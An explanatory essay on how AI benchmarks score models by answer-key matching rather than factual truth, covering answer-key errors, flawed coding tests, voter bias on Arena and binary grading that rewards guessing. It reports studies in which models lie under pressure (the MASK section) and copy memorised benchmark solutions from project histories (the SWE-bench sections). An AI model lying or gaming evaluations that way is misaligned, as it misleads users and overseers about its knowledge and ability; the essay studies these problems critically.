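# Why standard AI benchmarks measure narrow skills and do not test factual correctness

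## What a benchmark is, and what it means for an answer to be factually correct

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring an AI model's responses. The models discussed here are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce new text in reply to a prompt. A leaderboard publicly ranks models by one or more benchmark scores. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and buyers and researchers use them to decide what to adopt and what to work on next. Most of these scores measure how often a model's final answer agrees with an answer key, which is a list of reference answers or, for programming tasks, a set of test programs that the model's code has to pass. Checking whether the rest of the model's response is true takes a different kind of test.

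### One item, from question to rank

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break a benchmark into four parts: a problem, a dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard. Following one item (a single question in the dataset) through all of them makes the parts easier to see. Here is an invented one:

*A bakery fills 12 boxes with 8 rolls each and sells 5 of the boxes. How many rolls are left?*

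Suppose the correct answer to a benchmark question is 56. A model writes that bakers pack rolls in eights because a medieval law required it (there was no such law), works out that 7 boxes remain, multiplies 7 by 8 and finishes with "56". A marking program compares only the last number in the response with the answer key and records a 1, so the false claim about the law doesn't affect the score.

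If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 830 of the model's final answers match the reference answers, the model's accuracy, or share of questions answered correctly, is 83%. The leaderboard ranks it above a rival that scored 81%. Many leaderboards then average several benchmarks into one combined score, which is even less informative about any particular answer.

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the scoring step as an average error:

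error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of items, xᵢ is a question, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer and yᵢ is the answer in the key. In the bakery case, ℓ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, so accuracy is one minus the error. The formula compares the model's answer only with yᵢ, which is whatever the key's author wrote, and has no separate term for the truth. This hardly matters for arithmetic, where a careful author's key matches the truth, but it can matter a lot for other subjects.

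A model's average score on a benchmark is a fair estimate of how it would do on new questions of the same kind, if the benchmark's items are a large enough random sample of such questions and the model did not learn from those items in training.

The marking step is also more sensitive than the bakery example suggests. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) gave several older models the same multiple-choice science questions, with the same answer key, in two common prompt layouts. Changing the layout raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% and lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38.0% to 26.6%.

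### Five things that "correct" can mean

"Correct", "truthful", "faithful" and "honest" mean different things when applied to AI answers, though people use them interchangeably. A small example shows the differences.

A visitor asks a model when the town library closes on Saturdays. The model can see the library's leaflet, which lists 6 p.m., but the library has since changed its closing time to 5 p.m. The answer key was copied from the leaflet, so it also lists 6 p.m. The model learned about the change during training. When asked neutrally whether the printed hours are current, with the leaflet still in view, it always replies that the library now closes at 5. It could answer the visitor with either "6 p.m." or "5 p.m."

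| Property | What the marker compares | "6 p.m." | "5 p.m." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the answer key | The response and the key | Yes | No |
| Factual correctness | The response and the world | No | Yes |
| Grounding | The response and the document supplied | Yes | No |
| Honesty | The response and the model's own belief | No | Yes |
| Calibration | Confidence and how often the model is right | Needs many answers | Needs many answers |

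A benchmark built on this key would reward the reply that sends the visitor to a locked door.

The table gives no verdict on calibration because calibration describes a set of answers rather than a single one. If about nine in ten of all the replies a model gives with 90% confidence are right, the model is well calibrated, even if one of those replies gives the wrong closing time. A model that knows very little can also be well calibrated, as long as its confidence is low where its knowledge is limited.

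Honesty is the hardest of the five to test because it requires finding out what a model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to say otherwise. They ask each model about a fact several times in neutral terms. They also put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing publicity for a client with something to hide. A judge model (a language model that marks another model's responses) works out which version of the fact each response asserts, and a program compares them. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, the example counts as a lie. A prompt that offers "new evidence" might change the belief, so Ren and colleagues leave such prompts out. On a sample of 150 examples, their automatic verdicts agreed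 with human labels 86.4% of the time.

The results are a good reason to distinguish accuracy from honesty. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). No model that Ren and colleagues charted was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. The prompts were designed to tempt models to lie, so that figure does not show how often they lie in ordinary use, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Still, a test of factual knowledge would have ranked the larger models higher without showing that they tended to be less honest under pressure.

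Lying in this sense also differs from hallucination, which usually means a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The medieval bakery law is a hallucination if the model has no more accurate belief that the statement contradicts. Lies and hallucinations equally mislead a reader who relies on them, so factual correctness needs its own test.

### Why benchmarks took this form

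Benchmarking is older than language models. The history in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) begins with computer hardware, where buyers ran the same program on several machines to decide which to buy.

In AI research, the push for benchmarks came from a funder that had lost patience. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a 1966 project in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. Researchers kept failing to deliver on promises of that scale, and officials at DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, had no good way to tell whether anyone was making progress. Researchers showed small demonstrations, and the audience judged them by eye. One veteran interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered the performance metric of those years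 as amazement that a machine could do such a thing at all.

The Common Task Framework replaced this approach during the 1980s, with IBM's help. Everyone worked on the same concrete problem with the same public data, and the organisers scored each entry on data that the entrants had not seen. This was a much better test than whether a system amazed people. *More than Marketing?* (2024) explains that cheap and frequent scoring also sped up research, because researchers could change something, measure the effect and keep whatever helped, instead of waiting for an occasional formal evaluation.

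Benchmarks also grew out of school and professional exams, which are convenient because their questions are already written and their answers already agreed. Of the benchmarks examined in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 38.2% used items from human exams or other ready-made sources. But *Measuring what Matters* points out that a calculator-free maths exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score on it would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

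Shared tasks and exams both depend on answers that someone can mark cheaply, automatically and without dispute. Free text is hard to mark this way because the same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are language models, which are also the systems being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this the "Key Problem" and describe three ways around it. Evaluators can narrow the question until a simple program can mark the answer, using multiple choice, a short string to match or code to run. They can have a model do the marking and accept that its errors will affect the score. Or they can pay experts, which is slow and expensive and still leaves some bad judgements, including about factual correctness, which people are known to judge poorly.

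Benchmarks mostly test whether an answer matches a reference answer, which is a narrower question than whether it is factually correct. In Bean and colleagues' sample, 81.3% of benchmarks use exact matching, and 40.7% use no other metric. Judge models are used in 17.1%, and human ratings in 13.0%.

Marking open-ended text for truth fails on all three counts. A model asked for a paragraph on a minor medieval king may make a dozen separate claims, and looking up each one takes a lot of work. The marking can't be fully automated without trusting another model, which may share the same false beliefs. There will also be disputes, because reference works disagree, some claims are half right, and a claim that was true when the answer key was written can go out of date, like the library's closing time. Benchmark builders understandably preferred sums, whose numerical answers avoid these problems.

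The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that automating marking can lead evaluators to test what a machine can score instead of what they wanted to know. It still recommends automated tests as a practical foundation, because they scale and treat every model alike. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, also recommends them, particularly for organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that they cannot serve every purpose. A narrow test that anyone can rerun seems worth having, as long as nobody takes its score as evidence of something it didn't test.

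### Construct validity, and a review of 445 benchmarks

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. An intelligence test that mostly rewarded fast reading would have low construct validity, even if its scores were consistent. The same concept applies to AI benchmarks said to measure "reasoning" or "knowledge".

Bean and colleagues, in a project led by the Oxford Internet Institute, checked how carefully benchmark authors show that their tasks measure what they claim to measure. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for papers on language model benchmarks cut these to 2,189. They then used a small language model to remove the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For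 each paper, the reviewers recorded what the benchmark claimed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored answers, and what evidence the paper gave that the tasks supported the claim.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. In the bakery example, a model with 830 right answers out of 1,000 has a margin of error of a bit over two percentage points either way, so the rival on 81% could score higher on a new set of 1,000 questions. Without the margin, a reader of the leaderboard would conclude that the first model is better, though the two may be equally good.

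Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. So only about four benchmarks in ten started from a definition that most of the field would accept. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure of its target.

The review covers only peer-reviewed conference papers, so it misses benchmarks that companies release themselves. Most papers had one main reviewer, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that two people coded. A benchmark may also be valid even if its paper doesn't argue that it is, so its validity has to be checked separately.

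*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. If reasoning and knowledge are distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared marking format (multiple choice, exact match or judge model) predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. One well-known test of social bias produced rankings closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. Its items describe an ambiguous situation and reward the answer that there isn't enough information to say, so a model can fail through either prejudice or bad reasoning, and the score doesn't show which.

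Part of this overlap may come from a single general ability that improves a model's results on everything, which Desai and colleagues did not try to separate out. If so, leaderboard users could reasonably take a high rank in reasoning as a hint that a model also knows more. But Desai and colleagues compared reasoning and knowledge item by item using answers marked simply right or wrong, so the hint applies only to answers that someone checked against a key, which did not include the one about the medieval bakery law.

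## What reasoning, coding and voting leaderboards check

*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the benchmarks OpenAI graphed when it launched GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Most test science, programming, design or professional tasks, and one is a combined index. The benchmarks on such lists change every few months, much faster than the scoring methods do.

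| What the leaderboard marks | Examples | What has no effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen letter | MMLU-Pro, GPQA | The explanation before the letter |
| A final number or expression | Competition maths, FrontierMath | The working |
| A short answer that a judge model compares with a key | Humanity's Last Exam | The rest of the response |
| Whether code passes tests | SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench | The model's account of its code, and any behaviour that the tests don't cover |
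| A person's choice between two replies | Arena | Any error that the voter misses |

### Three false statements and full marks

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from law to virology. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, offers up to ten options per question instead of four, so a guess is less likely to be right. GPQA is harder still. It has 448 questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, and people with PhDs reach 65% on it, according to LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

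Here is a much easier question in the same format:

*Which planet has the shortest day? (A) Earth (B) Jupiter (C) Saturn (D) Mars*

Suppose a model writes that Jupiter is the planet nearest the Sun, that Galileo discovered it in 1610 and that it has a solid iron surface. It then says that Jupiter turns once in about ten hours and chooses B, the correct answer. The first three statements are false. Mercury is nearest the Sun, people knew of Jupiter in antiquity (Galileo found four of its moons), and Jupiter has no solid surface. The response still scores 1 because, as with the bakery sum, only the final answer counts. If another model wrote three true sentences about Jupiter and then chose C by mistake, it would score 0, even though its reply would be more useful to a student revising astronomy.

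Mathematics benchmarks work the same way, with a number in place of the letter. Developers often use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, also requires answers that a program can verify. A model is unlikely to guess the right answer, so getting it is decent evidence that much of the working was sound. But a model can spot a pattern in small cases, assume it always holds and reach the right number without a valid argument.

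Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors built it because models already scored above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Many of its answers are short phrases or quantities, and exact matching would mark "3,500 joules" wrong if the key had "3.5 kJ", so a judge model does the grading. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, OpenAI's o3-mini extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the key, and results vary slightly with the choice of judge and prompt.

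This is a fairly easy task for a judge model, because it only has to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing, which doesn't require knowledge of the chemistry. But the task doesn't include checking the answer key, so a mistake in the key affects the score.

The exam does collect some information about overconfidence. Scale Labs, which publishes a leaderboard for it, asks each model for its confidence and reports a calibration error beside its accuracy. But it ranks models by accuracy alone, so a lower calibration error does not improve a model's rank. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model from early 2026, an accuracy of 45.9% and a calibration error of 50%. Roughly speaking, the model's stated confidence was 50 percentage points away from its real success rate.

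Coding benchmarks run the model's code instead of comparing it with a reference solution. SWE-bench uses real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model sees a description of the bug and the code from before the fix. To get credit, the model's fix must pass every test in two sets that the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and checks that the bug is fixed. The second passes on the old code and checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

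Terminal-Bench gives a model a command line and a task, such as repairing a broken installation, then tests the machine's final state. Neither benchmark grades what the model tells its user. A model could fix a date error in the code, wrongly blame the operating system for it and still score 1.

### How often right answers come with wrong reasoning

The Jupiter reply is invented, but real models also seem to reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer, from three small models. Between 50% and 69% of each model's correct answers came with working that an automatic score rated as flawed. The average was 67.9% on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 55.4% on school arithmetic. These models are tiny by current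 standards, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to today's leading models. The gap between the two subjects still fits the Jupiter example, because factual questions leave more room to reach the right answer by association.

*GRACE* (2026) compares each reasoning step with a document supplied to the model, so it tests whether the step is faithful to the document, not whether it is true. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right final answer. In some, the model used a memorised fact instead of the document, and the fact happened to match the answer key. In others, it made a mistake, partly identified it and adjusted its conclusion. The second kind is less worrying because anyone who reads the whole trace also sees the correction.

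In *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether automatic evaluators can recognise bad reasoning in coding tasks. Their benchmark, CodeRQ-Bench, contains 732 reasoning traces from tasks in writing code, summarising it and finding bugs. Experts labelled the reasoning in each trace as correct or incorrect. In the two code-writing datasets, where the traces came from the DeepSeek-R1 model, the reasoning was incorrect in 250 of 341 traces.

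Existing evaluators mostly could not tell correct reasoning traces from incorrect ones. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect trace, a plain judge model scored the correct one higher 51% of the time on traces from SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the time on the other code-writing set. Guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues then reviewed 1,069 cases in which three published evaluators had misjudged a trace. In 709 of these the evaluator gave bad reasoning a high score, and in 360 it gave good reasoning a low one. Often the evaluator had accepted a plausible claim, such as how a library function behaves, without any means of looking it up.

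The study's own evaluator can search the web, and it also penalizes overconfident reasoning when the task is ambiguous. It was the best tool in the study, but it ordered only 64% to 72% of pairs correctly, depending on the dataset. Without the search tool, its accuracy on the SWE-bench traces fell from 64% to 48%, which is no better than chance, so checking the reasoning behind code depends heavily on checking facts.

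These results also give some support to test-based marking. On one of the code-writing datasets, every evaluator got the same figures whether Li and colleagues compared its scores with the quality of the reasoning or with the correctness of the final code. Either bad reasoning and bad code occurred together in that dataset, or the labels didn't separate them. The figures differ for bug detection, where the model only has to decide whether a piece of code contains a fault and can be right by luck. Passing a demanding set of tests is probably better evidence of sound reasoning than a correct yes-or-no answer.

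### Errors in the answer keys

A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had people recheck 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, and published the result as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer in the key, more than one defensible option or a question too unclear to answer. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked contained an error.

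An error rate of six or seven per cent in the answer key hardly matters when one model scores 50% and another 70%. But when the leading models all score above 90% and are a point or two apart, a model can move up the ranking by giving the same wrong answers as the key.

The harder exams have the same problem, and it is probably worse. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and suggested that around 30% of the answers could be wrong. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson, a synthetic element of which physicists have made only a few short-lived atoms. Chemists expect it to be a reactive solid, so it may be neither noble nor a gas. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, the benchmark's team partly replicated the finding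 and hoped to start revising the exam continuously. *HLE-Verified* (2026) provides a checked and revised version of the exam but leaves some disputed questions for others to settle.

The way the organisers selected questions is probably part of the reason so many doubtful answers got through the exam's two rounds of expert review. They tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). A question with a wrong answer key easily passes this filter, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong.

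An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key. If the models answer 90% of the 950 sound questions correctly, only 95 of those remain. If no model gives the wrong answer that the key requires, all 50 faulty questions remain too. The faulty share rises from 5% of the candidates to 34% of the exam. Expert reviewers then have to find the faulty questions in a set so specialised that few people could answer it.

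Benchmarks can contain many errors even in mathematics, the subject best suited to automatic marking. Mathematicians rarely disagree for long about whether an answer is right, but they do make mistakes on very hard problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a benchmark written by specialists, and the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A flaw in a problem need not make its answer wrong, so this doesn't mean that 42% of earlier marks were wrong.

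A benchmark with a perfect answer key can also mislead if the model saw the questions in training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found signs of such contamination in 13.8% of MMLU questions, and in 66.7% in the worst-affected subject. Rewording the questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics, so some of their correct answers depended on the wording. Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the study found the most contamination in science and engineering rather than law or ethics. Models are also known to be sensitive to layout changes that have nothing to do with memory.

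### Tests that reject good code and accept bad code

A test suite is a program that serves as an answer key. It can fail working code if it's too strict, or pass broken code if it's too lax.

OpenAI had already tried to deal with this in 2024, when it asked software engineers to review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 good ones as SWE-bench Verified. Over the six months to early 2026, the best score on this set rose slowly from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them.

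In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a programmer had no need to reproduce. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would crash before any check ran. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description didn't include. One task described a single fault in a function for modular roots, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three.

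The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. A strong model kept failing these problems, so one would expect to find bad tests among them. About 82 were flawed, or 16% of all 500 problems, and the true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362. Even 16% is far more than the gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

The audit also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. With some prompting, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of the original fixes from memory. A model trained on the solution can pass a test that it would otherwise fail, so the score measures exposure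 to the benchmark as well as skill.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but soon retracted that recommendation after finding that many of the new benchmark's tasks were broken. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher reviewed those more closely and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the whole set), while a review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

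Some of the broken tasks were too easy to pass. The engineers thought that weak tests, which accept incomplete fixes, were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents put this at 4.1%. Anyone correcting the scores needs to separate weak tests from strict ones, because weak tests raise scores and strict tests lower them. Frontier models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70%, so the best models must have passed a good number of broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and copying probably explains others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after it found some models copying solutions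 from the projects' change histories.

OpenAI sells some of the models in these rankings, so it has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail. But an independent audit of the full set, in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. That is compatible with OpenAI's figure, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass. OpenAI would also have had little reason to report weak tests if it were only looking for excuses, because weak tests inflate its models' scores.

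### What voters reward

Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena, does without an answer key altogether. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply before learning which models wrote them. The site turns the votes into ratings with a formula much like the one for chess players:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. The site finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. A false claim lowers a model's rating only if it leads people to vote against the reply.

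Voters are poorly placed to notice false claims because people often ask questions they don't know the answer to. But they can see at once which reply is longer, tidier and more confident. In *Does Style Matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), who worked on Arena, tested how much length and formatting (headings, lists and bold text) affect the ranking. They added both to the rating formula and recalculated the ranking as if the replies had been alike in length and formatting. Length had by far the largest effect. Some small models with a polished style, such as GPT-4o-mini, fell sharply, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena later made the adjusted ranking its default.

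The adjustment removes some of the advantage of a long, well-formatted reply, but it doesn't check facts. A false answer can still beat a true one of similar length and formatting. Experiments in which researchers knew where the errors were are better sources of direct evidence on this.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) asked crowd workers and experts to compare answers that a model had written with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive the replies were and found that people noticed fewer factual errors when the tone was assertive. Participants' overall preferences also gave too little weight to factual correctness.

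Neither experiment used Arena's own voters, who choose their own prompts and may know more about them than a paid stranger would, and the models were much weaker than today's. There is also evidence that votes carry some information about quality, including accuracy. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues asked graduate students to judge a sample of the site's contests, using a search engine to check facts. The students agreed with the original voters between 72% and 83% of the time, and with one another only a little more often. But those contests set a strong model against weaker ones. When two leading models both write fluent, well-organised replies and one contains a wrong date, there's little reason to expect voters to notice it.

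### The case for narrow tests

These benchmarks are still useful. The tests check the claim that a model's repair fixes a fault, and they do so by running the code, which is a more direct check than comparing two strings of text. A program that passes good tests does what they require, even if its author can't explain why. For someone who wants a working program, this is often the most important kind of correctness.

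Knowledge exams test facts too. A model that knows which enzyme a drug blocks will do better on a question about it than one that doesn't, even if no one reads either model's explanation. Audits have found errors in the answer keys, but most of MMLU's questions passed, as did most of the doubtful chemistry and biology set. These errors don't prove that the scores are meaningless. A model that rises from 40% to 90% on a test like this has almost certainly learned something.

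Benchmark builders have often been more careful than their readers about what a score means. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the paper on Humanity's Last Exam, states that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own, although the exam's name gives a different impression.

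A narrow test misleads only when someone reads it as a broad one, and that does happen. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of that index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The index can still be a good summary of benchmark results, but a high score doesn't show that a model can do an employee's job.

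Google made a similar point about the field in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, describing "most benchmarks" as "measuring these domain-specific capability ceilings", meaning the hardest work a model can do in subjects such as maths, coding and science. Google was introducing its own benchmark, so it had a reason to stress what others lacked. But it also sells models that do very well on existing benchmarks, which makes the claim more credible.

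*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tests whether a model can answer easy questions every time. It has 544 prompts in text and images. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. The generous score credits a family if the model can solve it within four attempts, while the strict score requires consistent success across repeated attempts and across the variants.

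The difference can be large even when a model rarely fails. If a model is right on 97% of single attempts and its errors fall at random, it will get four attempts in a row right only about 89% of the time. The five best models in the study were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and reached 100% on the generous score, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict score. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best of them, at 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the generous and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

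These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd to a person. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text. On other benchmarks too, testing a model only once per question can make it look nearly perfect when it is unreliable.

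One of the weaknesses the researchers set out to study was how models handle questions with false premises, which brings the exam a little closer to testing factual correctness. But they chose tasks with answers that are easy to mark objectively, and the score depends only on those answers.

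## How right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most of the benchmarks described so far give zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) argue that this is a large part of the reason models still make things up. They compare a language model to a student taking an exam with no penalty for mistakes, who does best by filling in every blank. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. His birthday is in the autumn, but in three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

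### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Binary grading gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including abstention. Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability p of being right.

1. If the model answers, it scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. Its expected score is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.
2. If it abstains, it scores 0 for certain.
3. Answering is therefore better whenever p is above zero.

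Some answer always has a nonzero chance of being right, because the answer key accepts at least one response. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also applies to a model that searches the web and finds nothing conclusive.

The proof shows that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, but not how much. A blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average with four options, and a tenth with MMLU-Pro's ten. A blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing on 1,000 birthday questions would add about three correct answers. The incentive is strong on multiple-choice tests and wherever the model's guess has a decent chance of being right, but very weak for invented dates like the ones DeepSeek-V3 gave.

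In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models have the same knowledge, and so the same chance of answering each question correctly. That chance is 100% for 50 of the questions, 80% for another 25, and 20% for the last 25. The first model answers only the 50 questions with a 100% chance, so it gets 50 right and none wrong. The second answers every question and on average gets 50 + 20 + 5 = 75 right and 25 wrong, which puts it 25 points ahead on the leaderboard.

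Some users would be right to prefer the second model. A programmer who can test every suggestion in a few seconds loses little from a bad one and gains 25 more good ones. But a wrong answer could harm a patient asking about drug doses, and binary grading ranks the second model higher for both users.

### Ten benchmarks and a partial exception

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten popular benchmarks score abstention. Nine use binary grading and give no credit for it: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam, two maths sets (MATH and Omni-MATH), two reasoning sets (BBH and MuSR) and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. In the tenth, WildBench, a judge model rates replies from 1 to 10, so "I don't know" can get some credit, but it may still score lower than a fair reply that contains a hallucination. Four of the ten use a judge model, which sometimes accepts a confident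 wrong answer and so slightly increases the reward for guessing.

Ten is a small sample, but other well-known benchmarks follow the same pattern. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) makes the same complaint about MMLU, HellaSwag (sentence completion), HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

The leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error beside accuracy, which partly addresses the problem of rewarding guesses. A guess given with 10% confidence is at least as useful to the reader as no answer, since the reader can ignore it. But calibration error does not affect a model's rank.

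Calibration error is also a poor target by itself. A model that is right on 46% of questions and always states 46% confidence has a calibration error of zero, even though its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to trust. Ravikumar recommends also reporting the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model that states high confidence in its right answers and low confidence in its wrong ones gets a much better Brier score than one that always states 46%.

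### Making wrong answers cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. The number t is the confidence target. To see why the penalty has that form, take a model whose answer has a probability p of being right. Answering beats abstaining when

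p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by (1 − t) and moving the penalty to the other side gives

p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t

Both sides contain −pt, which cancels and leaves p > t. So answering raises the expected score exactly when the model's chance of being right is above the target.

- For t = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5/0.5 = 1 point.
- For t = 0.75, it is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points.
- For t = 0.9, it is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points.

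The September 2025 version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. That penalty corresponds to t = 2/3. Ravikumar dates a later version, in *Nature*, to April 2026.

The rule is much older than language models. Ravikumar traces it to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input. Some exams for people also deduct points for wrong answers, including India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

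The table below applies the penalties to the two invented models and to a third that has the same knowledge and answers whenever its chance of being right is above the stated target.

| Target | Penalty per error | Answers only when certain | Always answers | Follows the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 50 | 0 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 50 | −150 | 50 |

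Kalai and colleagues call what the third model does behavioural calibration. A tester can check for it by running the same questions at several targets and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers, without asking the model to state its confidence.

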